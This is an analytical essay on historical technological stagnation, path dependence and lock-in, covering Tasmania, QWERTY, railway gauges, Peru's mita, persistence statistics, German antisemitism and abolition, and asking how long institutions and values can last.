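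Tasmanians may also have stopped fishing because they had better sources of food. Seals, seabirds and shellfish provide plenty to eat, and seals have far more fat than most fish. People could have stopped making bone tools once they no longer did the work that required them. Tasmanians also appear to have developed new skills, since in later centuries they used bark or reed boats to reach offshore islands. Archaeologists have good evidence that people at certain sites stopped using bone tools and eating fish, much weaker evidence that they forgot how to make the tools or catch fish, and hardly any that Tasmanian technology declined as a whole.

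British settlement of Tasmania began in 1803, and violence and disease killed most of the island's people within about thirty years. Aboriginal Tasmanians today descend from the survivors. Contact ended the island's isolation but destroyed its society, so this was not a recovery from stagnation.

### Whether political division prevents stagnation

The historian Donald Cardwell observed in 1972 that no nation has been very creative for more than a historically short period. Mokyr named this "Cardwell's law" and attributed it to vested interests resisting innovation, which also cause stagnation in Krusell and Ríos-Rull's model. Resistance in one country matters less on a continent of competing states, because a rival can take the lead.

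Division into many countries could keep innovation going even if Cardwell's law holds for each of them, provided that they can learn from each other. Suppose each country is inventive a fifth of the time, independently of the others. A single country then produces nothing new for 80% of its history, but ten countries are all uninventive at once only 11% of the time (0.8^10), and twenty countries only 1%.

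Mokyr thinks Europe met that condition unusually well. Scholars wrote to each other across borders in Latin, and a writer threatened by one government could move to another country or publish there. Walter Scheidel makes a similar case in *Escape from Rome* (2019). After the Roman Empire fell, no one ruled most of Europe again, so no one could shut down innovation everywhere, and military competition pushed states to improve their institutions.

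China's history also offers some support. China was most inventive under the Song, when it faced strong neighbouring states, and its long slowdown came mostly under dynasties that ruled all of China. In Japan, firearms improved while warlords fought each other and stopped improving after one family won.

But Europe might have been divided for reasons that also made it rich. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues study what caused the division using a computer model in which neighbouring states fight over a world map of hexagonal cells, based on real terrain and farmland. Chance affects when wars start and who wins, so each run gives a different history, but China usually unites and Europe usually stays divided.

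Philip Hoffman had objected that mountains cover over 37% of modern China but little more than 10% of Europe. The model suggests that the position of the mountains matters more than their extent. European ranges separate several regions of similar size, such as Spain, Italy and France. Northern China has one large fertile plain, and a state that controlled it could dominate the rest of China. Either the terrain or the pattern of good farmland is enough to produce the difference in political unity, so it disappears only when the simulation removes both.

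This makes it less likely that Europe was divided because of its culture or its economy. It doesn't show that division caused the Industrial Revolution, because the model covers states and wars but doesn't explain technology. The model also predicts state formation less well in Africa and the Americas, where large states grew more slowly than in the simulations.

Other divided regions count against a simple version of the theory that political division promotes innovation. Southeast Asia had many small states and did not industrialise on its own, though Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues suggest that Europe's medium-sized states were better placed than Southeast Asia's tiny and fragile ones. India was also divided for much of its history, including the decades before British conquest. Italy's competing city-states were among the richest places in the world around 1300, but Italy industrialised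 long after Britain. Germany had hundreds of states in the eighteenth century and industrialised mainly after a customs union joined many of them into one market. Western Europe was divided for more than a thousand years before the Industrial Revolution. Tasmania's bands were also independent, so no central ruler could have stopped them from inventing.

Supporters of the theory can explain most of these cases by adding conditions, such as states of the right size, a shared culture and freedom to move. The conditions are plausible, but each one makes the theory harder to test, because only one region industrialised first. Division alone is clearly not enough to prevent stagnation. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that when one society stops innovating, another can later supply the innovations it missed.

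### What a world without outsiders would lose

Before about 1800, hardly any society achieved a lasting rise in income per person, so much of what looks like China's failure was normal worldwide. The modern growth of leading economies is the unusual event that needs explaining.

These four cases still can't be used to calculate a probability of stagnation, because writers chose them for having stopped at something, without counting the similar societies that kept innovating. If these were the only stalls, the rate would be 20% among twenty comparable societies but 1% among four hundred. A proper estimate would need a list of societies chosen without regard to how they turned out, a definition of stagnation fixed in advance, and a count of the years each society was at risk. The cases also differ widely in scale. Their populations range from a few thousand people to hundreds of millions, and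 what stalled ranges from one kind of weapon to an entire economy. None involved AI systems doing research, which could keep inventing after people had lost the interest or the means to do so.

The cases are more useful as evidence about how stagnation ends. Foreign ships and weapons pushed China and Japan to adopt industrial technology, and competition with richer countries helped force reform in the Soviet Union. Contact with outsiders was also dangerous, since it led to the conquest of Tasmania, and the arms race probably worsened the Soviet slowdown.

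A single world government would face none of these dangers, but it would also have no rival to copy and no foreign army to fear, so change would have to come from within. China's reforms after 1978 show that a large state can start growing again without being conquered, partly by letting provinces try different policies. But Chinese leaders could also see how much richer Japan, Taiwan and Hong Kong had become. A world government could still let its provinces experiment, but its leaders would have no independent country to compare them with.

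## How long technologies, institutions and values have persisted

Even in economies that keep growing, some things hardly change for centuries. High-speed trains run on a track width that suited horse-drawn coal carts, and German towns that attacked Jews in the fourteenth century were more likely to vote for the Nazis in the twentieth. Such cases are the closest we have to a historical record of lock-in. Most of them show that the past still influences the present, which is much weaker than showing that the present can't change.

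### How early chance can pick a technology

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur 1989) provides the standard model of technological lock-in. Two technologies, A and B, compete for customers who arrive one at a time in random order, half of whom naturally prefer A and half B. Each technology gets better as more people adopt it, because its makers learn from experience or users benefit from having the same system. Each customer picks whichever technology is better for them when they arrive and keeps it.

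Suppose customers value their favourite technology at 10 points and the other at 7.5, and each earlier adoption adds 1 point to a technology's value. Customers then choose the other technology once it is three adoptions ahead. Ten customers arrive, five favouring each technology.

| Customer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite | A | B | A | A | B | A | A | B | B | B |
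| Choice | A | B | A | A | B | A | A | A | A | A |
| A's lead | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The eighth customer prefers B, but A is now worth 12.5 points to them and B only 12, so they and everyone after them choose A. If the same ten people arrive in the reverse order, the first three choose B and the other seven follow. Only the order of arrival differs between the two runs.

Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, describes a version with weaker feedback, in which each adopter's favourite technology starts 2 points ahead and each adoption adds 0.1 to a technology's score. Each technology has an even chance of winning, and one wins once its lead passes 20 adoptions. Until then the lead rises and falls as if by coin toss, and a win takes a little over 400 adoptions on average. Without the feedback, early luck would average out and the market would tend towards an even split. Arthur (1983),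 in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, notes that the two technologies can also share the market if the benefits of further adoption level off.

The worse technology can win. In another of Arthur's examples, technology A gives each customer 10 points plus 0.1 for each earlier adoption, while B gives 4 points plus 0.3 for each. The first customer chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and nobody ever tries B. A hundred customers get 1,495 points in total, but would have got 1,885 if they had all chosen B. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that a company that owned B could sell it at a loss until it caught on and recover the money later. Puffert answers that nobody may know early on which technology will improve faster.

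### QWERTY and the railways

The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Sholes chose the layout in 1873 to stop his typewriter's type bars from jamming. The economic historian Paul David argued in 1985 that it became standard largely because typing schools happened to teach touch-typing on it first. Offices bought QWERTY machines because trained typists could use them, and students learned QWERTY because offices had the machines. In David's account, the same feedback later kept better layouts from replacing it, including the Dvorak keyboard of the 1930s. Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) quotes David's strongest claim, that competition drove the industry to standardise too early, and uses it to illustrate the view that people can't trust markets to choose well.

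Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. They showed that the experiments favouring Dvorak were unreliable, and cited ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2% to 6%, whereas Arthur had repeated a report of 35%. Puffert mentions a later estimate of about 10% by the ergonomics expert Donald Norman, but agrees that the cost of switching probably exceeds the benefit.

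Liebowitz and Margolis won the argument about whether QWERTY was an expensive mistake. They did much less to explain why QWERTY became the standard, and Puffert points out that they never addressed David's evidence about typing schools. The size of the mistake matters for persistence mainly because it limits how long people will put up with it. A layout that is 5% slower can survive for a very long time because hardly anyone gains enough from replacing it.

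George Stephenson took his track width of 4 feet 8½ inches from a coal tramway near Newcastle and used it for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830. His rivals for the contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. More than half of the world's railway routes now use Stephenson's width, though most engineers would have preferred a wider one. None of the original equipment is still in use, but the width has lasted because railways replace track and trains at different times, and each new piece has to fit the old ones. Spain still has a different width from France because conversion would cost an estimated $5 billion.

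A change in ownership can end this kind of persistence quickly. British railways carried coal in small, old-fashioned wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. According to research that Puffert reports, larger modern wagons would have cut operating costs by about 56%. But collieries and other firms owned many of the wagons, regulations protected those owners, and railways would have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone. After the Second World War the government nationalised the railways and the mines, and the small wagons soon disappeared.

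### Forced labour in Peru and technology in 1500

Institutions can affect people long after they end. From 1573 to 1812, the Spanish empire ran a forced-labour system in the Andes called the mita. According to MIT News, about 200 communities had to send a seventh of their workers to the silver mines of Potosí and the mercury mines of Huancavelica.

Dell (2010), in *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, compared districts on either side of the boundary of the area that had to send workers. In simplified form, the method estimates

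outcome today = γ × M + smooth effect of location + other differences

where M is 1 inside the boundary and 0 outside it. Climate and distance from the coast change gradually as one crosses the boundary, so a sudden jump in living standards there, γ, probably comes from the mita. Dell found that household consumption is about 25% lower in the former mita districts and that stunted growth among children is about 6 percentage points more common.

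The study also traces how the effect lasted. Mita districts had fewer large landowners and less education, and they still have worse road connections. Powerful landowners may have been the people most able to get roads built, so having fewer of them could have been a disadvantage. This evidence on the intermediate steps makes the result more convincing than a correlation between 1812 and today alone.

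*Was the Wealth of Nations Determined in 1000 BC?* (Comin, Easterly and Gong, 2010) compares countries' present income with how much technology their predecessors had adopted by 1000 BC, the year 0 and 1500 AD. The link with present income is strongest for technology in 1500. Technology in 1000 BC predicts technology in the year 0, which in turn predicts technology in 1500. But in the working paper, the link between technology in 1000 BC and present income appears only in some versions of the analysis.

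A chain of moderate correlations would produce this pattern. Suppose the correlation is 0.6 at each of the three steps, and each period affects later ones only through the next. The correlation between 1000 BC and today would be 0.6³, or about 0.22, and the earliest technology would account for about 5% of the differences in income today. Comin and colleagues suggest that using more technology makes the next technology cheaper to adopt, a feedback like the one in Arthur's model.

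*Another, Simpler Look* challenges them with figures on economic complexity, income and city size for eight to eleven world regions over up to ten thousand years. The ranking of regions stayed fairly stable for long periods but then changed. With so few regions, the comparison reveals little about any one country, but it suggests that an advantage can last a thousand years without determining which regions are rich today.

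### Whether the statistics exaggerate persistence

The most serious criticism of these studies, from the economist Morgan Kelly, is that neighbouring places tend to be alike, but the usual formula for the standard error treats each place as a separate piece of evidence. The standard error measures the likely error in an estimate, and researchers judge a result by its t-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by the standard error. Suppose a study covers 100 towns that fall into ten groups of ten identical neighbours. It has only ten separate observations, so the true standard error is about 3.2 times the reported one. A t-statistic of 5, which is very strong, should then be about 1.6, which chance could easily produce.

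Kelly (2019), in *The standard errors of persistence*, demonstrated the problem with artificial data. Standard tests often found highly significant links between unrelated random patterns that varied smoothly across a map, as rainfall does. According to the slides for Kelly's *Understanding persistence* (2020), 14 of 25 studies from leading journals report a t-statistic above 3.3, which should occur by chance about once in a thousand tests. When Kelly applied three basic checks for spatial trends to all 25 studies, the estimated effects typically shrank by more than half, and most of the well-known results were no longer statistically significant.

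A later paper, Kelly's *Persistence, Randomization, and Spatial Noise*, proposes a test. The researcher generates many sets of fake historical data that vary as smoothly across the map as the real data, then counts how many predict the present equally well. If 200 out of 1,000 do, the p-value is 0.2, and the real data are only weak evidence that history shaped the present.

A result that loses significance after a correction may still be true, because the correction can leave an effect half as large that is harder to distinguish from chance. Conquest, trade and disease also spread from place to place, so removing every spatial trend can remove real historical effects along with the noise. Dell's design is less exposed to the problem because it compares neighbouring districts, which removes most of the broad trends that worry Kelly, though one boundary could still coincide with some other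 local difference. Comin and colleagues are more exposed because they compare whole countries, and the countries that had the most technology in 1500 are close together geographically.

Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, again argue that poor controls for spatial patterns may explain the very large t-statistics in persistence studies. For now, it seems safest to put considerable weight on studies that compare neighbouring places and find a plausible mechanism, and little on the exact strength of worldwide correlations. Journals also have little reason to publish a paper showing that a historical event had no lasting effect, so published studies probably overstate how common persistence is.

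### Antisemitism in German towns

Values are harder to measure than roads or incomes, because nobody surveyed medieval opinion. When the Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people between 1348 and 1350, many Christians blamed the Jews, and mobs in some German towns attacked them. In *Persecution Perpetuated*, Voigtländer and Voth (2012) use these attacks as an indirect measure of how antisemitic a town was.

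Nearly 600 years later, the same towns saw more violence against Jews in the 1920s and gave the Nazi Party more votes. They also had more deportations after 1933, more attacks on synagogues and more letters to the antisemitic newspaper *Der Stürmer*. The pattern does not seem to come from a general tendency toward violence or extreme politics. The link is less likely to be an accident of one data set because it appears in several separate measures, but all of them come from the same towns, so spatial patterns could affect them together.

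The hostility was less persistent in cities with a lot of trade or immigration. This fits the idea that parents and neighbours passed it on, because newcomers would have brought other views and traders had reasons to get on with strangers. It also means local attitudes could change without a war or revolution.

The study compares towns, so it can't show that antisemitism in Germany as a whole stayed constant. Suppose that 60% of people in one town and 40% in another were hostile to Jews, and that these shares later fell to 15% and 10%. Hostility would still be 1.5 times as common in the first town as in the second, even though it had fallen by three quarters in both.

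### Whether slavery would have ended anyway

Slavery was thousands of years old when campaigners in Britain turned against it, and within about a century it was illegal in most of the world. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill uses abolition to argue that people can change values in ways that last a very long time. The review *William MacAskill, What We Owe the Future* describes his formula, which multiplies how much an outcome matters by how long it lasts and by its contingency. Contingency depends on whether the outcome would have happened anyway, and how much later. If slavery was certain to end by 1900, the abolitionists saved many millions of people from it but did not change the values of the distant future.

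MacAskill relies heavily on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, whose 2006 book *Moral Capital* examines why a British campaign against the slave trade began in the late 1780s. In the interview *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown traces the campaign to circumstances created by the American Revolution and its aftermath, and to the particular people who came together at that time. 80,000 Hours reports that Brown finds none of the arguments that abolition was inevitable convincing. On that view, a world in which slavery was still widespread in 2023 isn't far-fetched.

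Historians have debated for decades whether slavery was already doomed, either because the British economy was changing or because Enlightenment ideas were spreading, and abolitionists only hastened its end. According to HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023), almost all current scholarship at least implies that mass opposition to slavery was not inevitable. The economic explanation also fits the United States poorly, since the number of enslaved people counted in its censuses grew more than fivefold, from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly 4 million in 1860.

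Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* argues that MacAskill credits moral persuasion with ending slavery and neglects revolution, war and the payments governments made to slaveowners. Enslaved people in Haiti freed themselves by revolt, and it took a civil war to end slavery in the United States. If this is right, abolition depended less on a few British campaigners than MacAskill suggests. But wars and revolts can fail, so it doesn't follow that abolition was inevitable.

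Brown's evidence is strongest on timing. It is quite possible that without the American war no British campaign would have started in the 1780s, and that one would have started later, in Britain or elsewhere. If, without the British movement, each year had brought a 1% chance of another successful one, slavery would have had an 87% chance of ending within 200 years. With a yearly chance of 0.1%, the figure would be only 18%. Nobody can measure that yearly chance, because there is only one history to observe. In a passage that Just Impact's *Reclaiming Moral Capital* quotes, MacAskill cautiously calls abolition "at least arguably" an example of significant contingency. That seems right for the nineteenth century, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that slavery could have lasted indefinitely.

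### Lasting influence and the power to change

A persistence study, whatever its subject, fits an equation of roughly this form:

outcome today = change shared by all places + β × past event + everything else

The study estimates β, the effect of the past event. This is weak evidence of lock-in, which depends on whether the outcome can still change. β would stay the same even if the outcome changed by the same large amount everywhere. Other influences on the outcome could also be very large. In a study of 1,100 towns, a correlation of 0.1 gives a t-statistic of 3.3, which is statistically significant, but the past event accounts for only 1% of the variation in the outcome between towns.

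If consumption grows by 2% a year, the mita districts, which are 25% behind their neighbours, are about 15 years behind them. The gap is a serious injustice to the people who live there, but their grandchildren could be far richer than either group is now. It also need not be permanent, since a government could build the roads and schools that these districts lack.

Most of these cases therefore show path dependence but are poor examples of lock-in. Railways come closest to lock-in, because track width has hardly changed in two centuries. But engineers could change it if governments paid, and it has not stopped trains from becoming many times faster. The width lasted partly because people could improve almost everything else about railways without changing it. Values might persist in a similar way if they adapted to new circumstances but kept their central claims, as some religions have.

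### From centuries to millions of years

Even a perfect record of survival over centuries would be weak evidence about survival over millions of years. Suppose historians found 20 institutions that had each lasted 600 years and none that had failed. Those 12,000 combined years of survival would still be compatible with a yearly risk of collapse of 0.025%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that risk, the chance of lasting a million years is effectively zero. An even chance of lasting that long requires a yearly risk below about 0.00007%, and showing this from survival alone would take more than four million combined years of records without a failure.

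These figures assume that the risk stays constant, but it may fall as things age. If anything has an even chance of lasting as long again as it already has, a 2,000-year-old religion would have about a 1 in 500 chance of reaching a million years, far higher than the constant-risk figure for the institutions. Both assumptions fit a few centuries of data reasonably well, but the choice between them affects the answer far more than anything in the historical record does.

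The Wilson Quarterly's *How Nations Get Ahead* reports that Comin, Easterly and Gong don't claim to predict the future, because technology now spreads much faster than it used to. AI could change conditions even more. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that it would remove the main reasons past regimes fell. If they are right, past failure rates would not apply. But past examples of persistence can't support their claim either, because Arthur's customers, Peru's villages and Germany's towns had no ruler who could copy minds exactly or watch everyone at once.

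History helps identify what a permanent regime would have to prevent. Trade and immigration weakened inherited hatred in German cities, a change of ownership removed Britain's coal wagons, and campaigns, revolts and wars ended legal slavery. Foreign pressure ended the long technological standstills in China and Japan. To last a million years, a regime would have to block or survive all of these sources of change, including those that began with a small group of people nobody in power had thought important.
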